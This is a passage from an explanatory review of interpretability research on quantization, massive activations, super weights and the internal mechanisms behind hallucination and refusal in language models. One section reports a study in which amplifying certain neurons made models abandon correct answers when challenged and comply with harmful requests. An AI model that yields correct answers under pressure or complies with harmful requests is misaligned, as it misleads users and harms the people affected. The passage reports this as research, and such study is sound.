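Engineers often quantize activations as well, because arithmetic on small integers is faster, but activations have much more extreme outliers than weights. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of Llama 2 7B on short texts. Of about 40,000 activations after a middle layer, at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2 and 99% were below roughly 1.1. A single 8-bit scale covering the two largest, which have opposite signs, would have a step of about 16, so nearly everything else would round to zero.

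The massive activations were always in the same two dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and kept almost the same values until layer 30. They differ from the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, which are dimensions with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which contained massive activations.

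To find out what the massive activations do, the researchers set them to zero or to their average over 100 texts at the layer where they first appear.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy (%) | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

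Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive values, but they carry no information about the text, since replacing them with a constant works just as well. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, fixed terms the model adds whatever the input is.

The biases affect attention. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that draws attention from heads that have nothing useful to copy. Sun and colleagues found that in the layers after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them. The vectors that heads copy from these tokens are nearly identical from one position to the next and similar across texts, so attending to a sink adds little more than a constant to the head's output.

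### A single weight that the model can't lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight out of billions, which they call a super weight, can multiply perplexity by about a thousand and reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions to the level of guessing. According to the chip company Graphcore's summary of the paper, super weights are in the output matrices of MLP blocks, and in most cases a massive activation arises when one of them multiplies a single large input. Graphcore adds that super weights make very common words such as "the" less likely, which helps the model write complete sentences.

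*House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations further back, to the neurons of an early MLP block, and links them to the block's two input matrices. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single dimension of that block's input controls whether they appear. In a gated MLP block, each neuron's activation is the product of two terms that both depend on the input. If one input dimension becomes large enough to dominate both terms, the output grows roughly with the square of that dimension. Mao and colleagues show that the output then consists mainly of a few columns of the output matrix, which already have the shape of a massive activation.

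Together, these findings describe a chain of causes that starts when one input dimension drives a few neurons to extreme values at certain tokens. A super weight turns these values into a massive activation, the residual stream carries it through most of the network, and later attention heads use the token as a sink. The token where this happens is not always the first. In Mistral 7B, *House of Cards* found massive activations at the first period instead, but adding the special beginning-of-text token at the start of the text moved them there.

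Super weights are a much clearer case of localization than knowledge neurons, because removing a single one has an enormous effect. But a weight can be essential to a model's current computation without being a good place to add something new. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested whether a model can learn by changing only its largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and reports that this fails.

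### Changes to quantization and architecture

The simplest approach is to keep the super weights at 16 bits, which takes almost no extra memory because there are so few of them. Graphcore's summary reports that this greatly improves round-to-nearest quantization, which rounds every weight independently and uses no sample text. Other methods target the activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes two that leave either selected parts of the network or a prefix of the text unquantized. It also reports that Gemma 3's massive activations became infinite even without quantization to integers, because they exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500.

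*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) explains tokens with very large vectors using the singular vectors of a matrix that approximates each layer, and uses the result to improve quantization. In mixture-of-experts models, the sensitive part may be an entire expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are critical in many open models.

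Low-rank compression has more trouble with such weights. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), reproducing a single super weight accurately required a rank of at least 1,500, and reproducing all the weights that another method had marked as critical required nearly full rank. Truncation keeps the components that reduce the total error most, so it may not reproduce an individual entry accurately until it has reproduced most of the rest of the matrix. However, the results were similar in a layer without a super weight, so super weights are not the main reason low-rank compression loses detail.

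Developers can also change the architecture so that massive activations are unnecessary. Sun and colleagues added a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ to every attention head in GPT-2. A head with nothing to copy could attend to this extra pair instead of a real token. The modified model performed as well as the ordinary one and had no massive activations. This is good evidence for their explanation, which predicted the effect of changing the architecture before training. But they tested only a small GPT-2 model and did not measure whether the modified model was easier to quantize.

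OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, have a simpler version of this mechanism. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias $b$ in the denominator of its softmax. If $s_j$ is the head's score for token $j$, its attention weight is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If a head gives three tokens a score of −4 each, an ordinary softmax would give each a third of the attention. With $b = 0$, the three weights add up to about 5%, so the head copies almost nothing from the tokens. The remaining 95% goes to the bias, which adds nothing to the stream because, unlike the pair in Sun and colleagues' experiment, it has no value vector.

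OpenAI compares the bias to earlier work on attention sinks, so this research reached a widely available model. The model card's description of the architecture doesn't compare the model with one that lacks the bias, so it doesn't show that the bias helps with quantization. The models are also heavily quantized, but by a different method. OpenAI stored the experts' weights, over 90% of the total, at 4.25 bits each and continued training with that format, which lets the weights adapt to the rounding. The larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

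### Choosing weights for a task

Task-Circuit Quantization (TACQ), the method from Xiao and colleagues' paper, looks for the weights that a specific task depends on. It stores these at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 2 or 3 bits with GPTQ. The score it uses to choose them comes from attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that circuit researchers use in place of many separate patches. For an activation $a$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the estimate is

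$$|a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupt}}| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|$$

Xiao and colleagues use weights in place of activations. Their corrupted model gets the same text as the clean one but has quantized weights. To find these weights, they run GPTQ on the whole model once and record each quantized value $W^{\text{quant}}$. They then multiply each weight's gradient by its rounding error to estimate how much rounding that weight would change the loss.

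This estimate is close to zero for any weight that happens to lie near one of the quantization levels. The researchers worried that it would overlook important weights for this reason, so they also multiply by the weight's size:

$$\text{score} = |W| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right| \cdot |W^{\text{quant}} - W|$$

Without the last factor, the score estimates the effect of deleting the weight. The next table shows three versions of the score for weights from the earlier example, using invented gradients.

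| Weight | Gradient | Rounding error | Gradient × error | Weight × gradient | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | **2.0** | 0 |
| 0.18 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 | **0.0144** |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| −0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0049 |

Each version of the score ranks a different weight first. The weight of 0.40 has the largest gradient and is the most harmful to delete, but its full score is zero because its rounding error is zero. Multiplying by the weight's size leaves the score at zero, whereas adding a second term could raise it.

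A score of zero does no harm if the recorded value is right, because the stored weight would be exact at 2 bits anyway. But the recorded value is only a forecast, since removing the selected weights from a row can shift the row's levels and also changes GPTQ's adjustments. An important weight that seemed to lie on a level could then have a sizable error despite its score of zero. The score also leaves out the harm that an outlier does to neighboring weights by stretching the step.

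TACQ typically keeps 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits. Each of these takes 32 bits because the file also stores its position. If a share $r$ of the weights is kept at 16 bits and the rest are stored in $N$ bits, the average is $N(1 - r) + 32r$ bits per weight, or about 2.1 when $N = 2$ and $r = 0.0035$.

### Results near 2 and 3 bits

Xiao and colleagues compared TACQ with four other methods and gave them all sample data from the task itself. SliM-LLM, the strongest of the four, stores important groups of weights with one extra bit and unimportant ones with one fewer. Spider is a test in which the model translates questions into database queries.

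| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Average bits | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Spider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 16 | 73.5 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9 | 26.8 | 0.2 |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.15 | 2.1 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| SpQR | 2.14 | 1.2 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| TACQ | about 2.1 | 36.1 | 49.2 | 21.9 |
| SliM-LLM | 3.125 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| TACQ | 3.12 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 60.4 |

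Near 2 bits, TACQ is far ahead of the other methods, although the model still loses half its accuracy on GSM8K. Near 3 bits, its lead over SliM-LLM is one or two points, and on GSM8K the lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Xiao and colleagues had to give SpQR a base of 1 bit per weight to match the others' size near 2 bits, so its results there are not a fair measure of the method. TACQ still came out ahead in a separate comparison with matched settings.

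A large model stored in about 2 bits per weight should also be compared with smaller models at higher precision. Quantized to 2.1 bits with TACQ, Qwen 2.5 32B takes up roughly 8 gigabytes and scored 72.5% on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues compare this to the 7B model at 16 bits, which takes up roughly 15 gigabytes and scored 73.9%. But TACQ also shrinks the 7B model to about 3 gigabytes at 3.1 bits, and that version scored 70.9%. The quantized 32B model therefore uses nearly three times as much memory as the quantized 7B model and scores 1.6 points higher on this test.

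### How much of the gain comes from localization

Xiao and colleagues also tested simpler scores, changing only the rule for choosing which weights to keep at 16 bits.

| Score for choosing weights | MMLU near 2 bits (%) | MMLU near 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient, with its sign | 34.2 | 61.7 |
| Gradient squared | 41.8 | 62.2 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 42.7 | 62.1 |
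| Gradient × rounding error | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Weight × gradient | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| All three factors | 49.2 | 63.9 |

Choosing the largest weights works worst, so an outlier is not necessarily a weight that the task depends on. Most of the improvement comes from using the gradient on task examples. Multiplying the gradient by the rounding error, the factor that Xiao and colleagues adapted from circuit research, adds about five points near 2 bits. Multiplying it by the size of the weight instead helps just as much, and that product was already a familiar pruning score. Using all three factors adds only another 1.3 points. Near 3 bits the full score's advantage is doubtful, because it reaches 63.3% in the main experiment, the same as weight times gradient.

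The choice of sample data mattered more than these refinements. On the humanities part of MMLU, TACQ scored 48.0% near 2 bits when it used humanities questions to compute the gradients and run GPTQ, 37.6% with science questions and 31.2% with Wikipedia text. With Wikipedia text it did worse than SliM-LLM did with humanities questions (35.3%). A model compressed for one task may lose accuracy on others, so an engineer should choose sample data that represents what users will ask.

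The paper calls the selected weights a circuit, but its method only measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight separately. It doesn't show what any of the weights do or how they work together. In circuit research, these weights would count only as candidates, which researchers would still have to test with ablations. The gains near 2 bits are real, and the score was inspired by attribution patching, but the method borrows a measure of importance rather than applying a known mechanism. The explanation of massive activations is much closer to mechanistic understanding, because it identifies their function and correctly predicted what would happen when developers supplied that function in another way.

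The estimate relies on a questionable approximation. It uses only the first-order effect of a change on the loss, whereas GPTQ's derivation ignores first-order effects by assuming that a trained model's gradients are close to zero. Both can work because individual examples can have large gradients that cancel when averaged. This would explain why using the signed gradient, which lets examples cancel, scored 8.5 points lower than using its absolute value. The estimate may also be inaccurate because moving billions of weights to only four levels per row is a large change, and the score is calculated as if each weight were the only one to move.

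### Which abilities fail first

Xiao and colleagues also tested plain GPTQ on Llama 3 8B Instruct at different precisions, first with general web text as sample data and then with examples from the test's own domain.

| Accuracy (%) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, web text | 66.5 | 66.5 | 62.3 | 45.7 | 24.6 |
| MMLU, task examples | 66.5 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 56.3 | 26.7 |
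| GSM8K, web text | 73.5 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, task examples | 73.5 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 52.0 | 2.9 |

The model loses almost no accuracy at 8 bits. At 4 bits with web text, its accuracy falls by 11 points on GSM8K and four on MMLU. At 3 bits, it keeps about half of its margin over guessing on MMLU but less than a quarter of its accuracy on GSM8K. Performance on written math therefore declines sooner than performance on multiple-choice questions, as it did when researchers removed layers.

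Xiao and colleagues suggest, as Men and colleagues did for pruned models, that small errors accumulate as the model generates text. They didn't test whether damage to the computation of individual steps is a better explanation. One of their examples from a 2-bit GPTQ model suggests that individual steps can fail. Given a problem about a woman who sells her leftover eggs for $2 each, the model repeated the story almost correctly but never worked out how many eggs were left, and concluded that she earned $2.

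A compressed model can also get worse at recalling facts while its general scores remain good. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) review several such findings in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. Jaiswal and colleagues found in 2024 that perplexity may not reveal failures on knowledge-intensive tasks. *Through a Compressed Lens*, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, traced losses in factual recall to changes in particular neurons and layers. In another study, 7-bit quantization of Gemma 2 2B degraded 18.7% of the active features in a sparse autoencoder even though perplexity improved slightly. Other work found that overall accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

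These findings don't establish whether factual recall or reasoning fails first. GSM8K requires written answers and MMLU offers four choices, so the gap between their results partly reflects the format. A fairer test would compare single-fact questions with single calculations, in the same format and on the same quantized model.

### Does compression hurt larger models more?

Gupta and colleagues studied how well the rest of a model makes up for damaged attention heads. They used the task from the pruning experiments, in which the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", and measured how much higher the logit for "Mary" was than the logit for "John". Retrieval heads increase this difference by copying "Mary". Copy-suppression heads reduce it, but they subtract less when the retrieval heads get weaker. Other components may also contribute more. If $D$ is the direct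 contribution that the damaged heads lost and $H$ is the drop in the final logit difference, then the rest of the model made up for $D - H$.

The researchers compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed retrieval heads until each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the repair restored about 0.55 logits, so the preference for "Mary" ended up slightly higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not restored.

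| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression before any damage, relative to the final preference | 25% | 5% |
| Share of the loss left after copy suppression weakens | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other heads (with a loss of about 0.8 logits) | 80% | 9% |
| Share of the loss that reaches the output when retrieval heads are stored at 4 bits | 55% | 91% |

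Larger models have less suppression to reduce, and the changes in their other heads have a smaller combined effect. Even so, holding the responding heads in the 12B model at their original outputs increased the harm by a further 0.30 logits. OPT, an older family of models from Meta, showed the same trend under 4-bit storage. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

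The paper's title claims more than this comparison can show. The total harm depends on how much compression damages the heads and how much of that damage the model repairs. Gupta and colleagues aimed for equal damage across model sizes, so they measured only the repair. The same 4-bit format may damage a larger model's heads less. The 1.4B and 2.8B models never reached a loss of 0.5 logits, even with 40 and 170 heads quantized, respectively. The study also simulated the quantization, applied it only to retrieval heads and tested it on a single task. The 12B model lost about 0.6 logits of its initial 4.3-logit preference for "Mary", which still leaves "Mary" well ahead on average.

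By contrast, the larger model lost less of its score in Xiao and colleagues' tests of whole models. Near 2 bits, Qwen 2.5 32B kept 88% of its original MMLU score with TACQ, while the 7B model kept 76%. With SliM-LLM, they kept 76% and 65%. Larger models may therefore repair less of the damage to a small circuit and still lose less overall, either because rounding damages them less in the first place or because their MMLU scores depend less on any one circuit.

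## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Compression can damage a model's recall, but uncompressed models also give false answers. A model gives a false answer when it fails to produce the right one and then outputs another instead of "I don't know." Researchers have mostly studied these two failures separately.

### Where recall breaks down

In the three-stage account of recall, MLP blocks retrieve information about a subject, and attention heads later extract the requested attribute. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) investigates which stage fails when the answer is wrong. The study tested three models on about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is", each with a single right answer.

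For each wrong answer, one study used the logit lens to rank the vocabulary by the output of every MLP block at the last token of the subject's name. If the right answer never ranked in the top 1%, the study counted the error as an enrichment failure, meaning that the model had retrieved too little about the subject. If the right answer reached the top 1% in any layer, it counted the error as an extraction failure, meaning that attention heads in upper layers didn't pick the right attribute from those retrieved.

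| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts completed correctly (%) | 49.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Enrichment failures (% of errors) | 22.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Extraction failures (% of errors) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 32.7 |

These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. The right answer needs to pass it in only one of Llama 2's 32 layers, so a token with a random rank in every layer would pass about 28% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{32}$). In some of the extraction failures, the model may therefore have retrieved nothing useful.

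Patching gave independent support for the distinction. The researchers added noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the noise samples that made the model prefer the right answer to its original wrong one. They then patched single MLP and attention outputs between the noisy and original runs. Lower MLP blocks at the subject's tokens had the largest effects on enrichment failures, and upper attention heads at the end of the prompt had the largest effects on extraction failures. But noise can't supply a missing fact, so it may have helped only by weakening the link between the name and the wrong answer. In that case, the patches show where the wrong answer came from rather than where the right one was lost.

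The two kinds of error also differ in ways that don't depend on the logit lens. In extraction failures, the subject's embedding is more similar to the wrong answer's (1.69) than to the right answer's (1.17). A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia would fit this pattern. In enrichment failures, both similarities are weak (0.81 and 0.47). Average entropy was slightly lower in enrichment failures (4.54) than in extraction failures (4.76), which suggests the models were slightly more certain in enrichment failures, although Yu and colleagues write that they were less certain.

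### Training both stages

To correct these errors, Yu and colleagues added a term to the usual fine-tuning loss. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$ and the model's wrong answer $y'$, the term is

$$-\sum_{l \in L_m} \log p_m^{(l)}(y \mid x)\; -\sum_{l \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(y \mid x)}{p_a^{(l)}(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens gives for the MLP and attention outputs in layer $l$, and $L_m$ and $L_a$ are the chosen ranges of layers. The first sum trains MLP blocks to add the right answer to the residual stream, and the second trains attention to favor that answer over the wrong one.

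The researchers trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly. They tested it on paraphrases of those questions and on questions it had originally answered correctly. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Natural Questions (%) | Fine-tuning: errors corrected | Fine-tuning: right answers kept | With the added term: errors corrected | With the added term: right answers kept |
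|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 82.3 | 47.6 | 95.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9 | 89.9 | 46.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 34.4 | 86.0 | 43.8 | 89.4 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers, training with the added term corrected roughly 4 to 11 percentage points more of the errors than ordinary fine-tuning did. Both methods used the same training questions, so the added term seems to help. However, the researchers didn't test it on randomly chosen layers, so it's unclear whether the choice of layers mattered.

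The test also measures something closer to model editing than to a general cure for hallucination. Every corrected question paraphrases one from the training set, so someone already had to know the answer. The results don't show whether the model invents fewer answers to new questions or admits ignorance more often.

### Features for known and unknown names

No training set can cover everything a model doesn't know, so it would help if the model's activations showed when a fact was missing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

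They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every feature they calculated a separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of known or unknown names that activate the feature. A feature that is active for 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. To avoid features that work only for players or only for songs, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature for which this minimum was highest. They did the same with the sign reversed to find a feature for unknown names. They also excluded features that often respond to ordinary text.

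The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and the movie "12 Angry Men", and another to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then steered the chat version of the model with these features, which they had found in the version without chat training. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly every question about unknown names, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when this feature was added. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

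The features also influence recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to a known name, these heads attended to the name less. Adding the known-name feature had the opposite effect. The unknown-name feature may therefore make a refusal more likely and also make it harder for the model to retrieve an answer.

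### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

In a 2025 report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they interact. They found that the model has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks it something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known names and known answers suppress it, which allows the model to respond.

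The main example compares Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, a name the model does not know. When a user asks which sport Jordan plays, features related to him activate the "known answer" features, which suppress the default refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal, so the model apologizes. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

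On this account, a false answer can result when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. A feature that detects familiar names is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the model knows a particular fact.

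The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that this explains only part of the behavior. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' usual activations. The explanation is also based on a few prompts in one model.

### Steering far beyond normal activations

Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, adding vectors with about twice the norm of the residual stream. A change that large may produce a refusal through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* by giving the features only values that they take on real prompts.

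They paired a question about an unknown name with a similar question about a known one, then copied a feature's value from the first prompt into the second. If $Y(c, z)$ is the refusal rate on prompts $c$ with the feature set to $z$, the share of the normal difference that the feature reproduces is

$$\rho = \frac{Y(\text{known}, z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known}, z_{\text{known}})}{Y(\text{unknown}, z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known}, z_{\text{known}})}$$

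Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known names. If copying the feature raises the refusal rate for known names to 15%, it reproduces 5 points of the 50-point difference, or one tenth.

In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the published features reproduced only a small fraction of the model's normal refusal behavior. The unknown-name feature had a strong effect only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its normal range. A separate direction for refusing instructions did work at normal values, so the test can detect real effects. The features distinguish known from unknown names and can force a refusal, but they seem to explain little of why the model normally refuses.

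Che and Li got mixed results with a direction calculated without an autoencoder, as the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from an unknown-name prompt into a known-name prompt had a strong effect, but the reverse did little. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Llama's results would make sense if any one of several signals can cause a refusal, and Gemma's if a refusal requires several signals together. In either case, the direction is only one part of the mechanism.

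Other models may not refuse by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3 1.7B on 784 questions. The model answered 30% correctly, refused 19% and got 51% wrong. It refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never refused. Recent dates seem to have triggered its refusals more than gaps in its knowledge did.

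Kazei turned most of the wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal by pushing the final activations in one direction. But only about a third became actual refusals, and forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its activations, worked just as well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei found no single feature for invented answers and suggests that the model tries to answer by default, whether or not it has the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the opposite default, and differences in training could explain this. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly.

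### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, made a narrower claim, that a tiny set of MLP neurons predicts when an answer is false. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. At each token $t$ of the answer, they measured how much neuron $j$ contributed to its block's output:

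$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

Here $h_t$ is the block's output and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. The researchers averaged these values over the answer and trained a logistic regression on the averages to detect false answers. Its loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, well below the 0.1% given in the paper's summary.

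The table compares them with the same number of random neurons. The invented names are fictitious products and other things that don't exist.

| Accuracy at detecting false answers (%) | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Biomedical: H-Neurons | Biomedical: random | Invented names: H-Neurons | Invented names: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 59.4 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
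| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 72.0 | 61.8 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 66.0 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 66.9 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia but also worked on biomedical questions. On invented names, however, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than one that used random neurons. Classifiers that used random neurons also did better than chance on trivia in every model, so information about false answers is spread widely across the network.

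Gao and colleagues tested what the H-Neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests, though the increase wasn't always steady. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general and that a false answer is one way of giving users what they asked for. The tests measured compliance, so they don't show how often suppressing the neurons prevents false answers to ordinary questions.

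The classifiers also worked on the same models before instruction tuning, and the tuning left the neurons' weights mostly unchanged. So the behavior probably began when the models were learning to predict text, whatever the neurons do.

### Testing whether the neurons are special

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They labeled answers more strictly and ran a separate search on each of three question sets.

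Detection worked again, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a random false answer gets a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.61 for MedGemma on web questions to 0.97 for Gemma on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues report larger gains than the original study on two of the three sets, but the figures aren't comparable because their gains are the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gains are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons.

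The identity of the neurons was much less stable. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons.

| | Trivia | Biomedical | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron (above 0.7) | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also selected with a squared penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

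Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match among those the search left out. The overlap score is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A score of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share about six.

The penalty explains why the selection can change easily. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, so that the classifier's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. The penalty on absolute weights is the same for $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. If one neuron fits the sample slightly better, it can receive all the weight, and the other neuron may fit a different sample better. A squared penalty is 1 for the first two choices but only 0.5 for the third, so it spreads the weight across both neurons. A neuron left out of the selection may therefore still carry information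 about false answers.

The selected neurons also varied between subjects. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three sets. The classifier trained on trivia still scored 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on web questions, so the signal carries over to other subjects better than the selection of neurons does. A few neurons, including one in layer 16, appeared in both models and may be worth testing individually.

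### Why suppression may not help

Cavus and colleagues also set the H-Neurons' activations to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and in MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, so the neurons affect the answers. But doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% in Gemma 3 4B and 46.7% in MedGemma.

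The paper gives a figure of 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers in Gemma. If this is the accuracy after suppressing them, then suppressing random neurons lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for H-Neurons. The significance test compares the model with suppressed H-Neurons only with the unmodified model, so it doesn't show that H-Neurons matter more than random neurons. Cavus and colleagues also didn't test other abilities, and they acknowledge that the drop could reflect general damage to the model.

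Accuracy can drop even when a model gives fewer false answers, because the scoring counts refusals as incorrect. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 falsely. If an intervention turned 30 of the false answers and 10 of the correct ones into refusals, accuracy would fall from 50% to 40%, but false answers would fall from 50 to 20. Researchers would have to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately to tell whether suppression helps.

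Even if it succeeded, an intervention of this kind could only make the model less likely to answer. It couldn't supply a missing fact, and it might block correct answers. Reducing compliance could also cause problems in systems that retrieve updated facts from a database, because they need the model to follow the supplied text instead of its own memory. Gao and colleagues count that behavior as a fault in one of their tests. They conclude that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

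## Can internal signals be used to reduce hallucination?

Turning H-Neurons up or down hasn't reliably controlled false answers, but engineers can use internal signals in other ways. They can push activations in a direction associated with true statements, flag doubtful claims as the model writes them, or use the signals as a reward in training.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered individual attention heads in LLaMA 7B toward true answers. To choose the heads, they paired each TruthfulQA question with true and false answers and trained one probe per head to tell the two apart. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance.

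They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. For each one they found the direction $\theta_h$ that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. At every token the model writes, the method changes the head's output $x_h$ to

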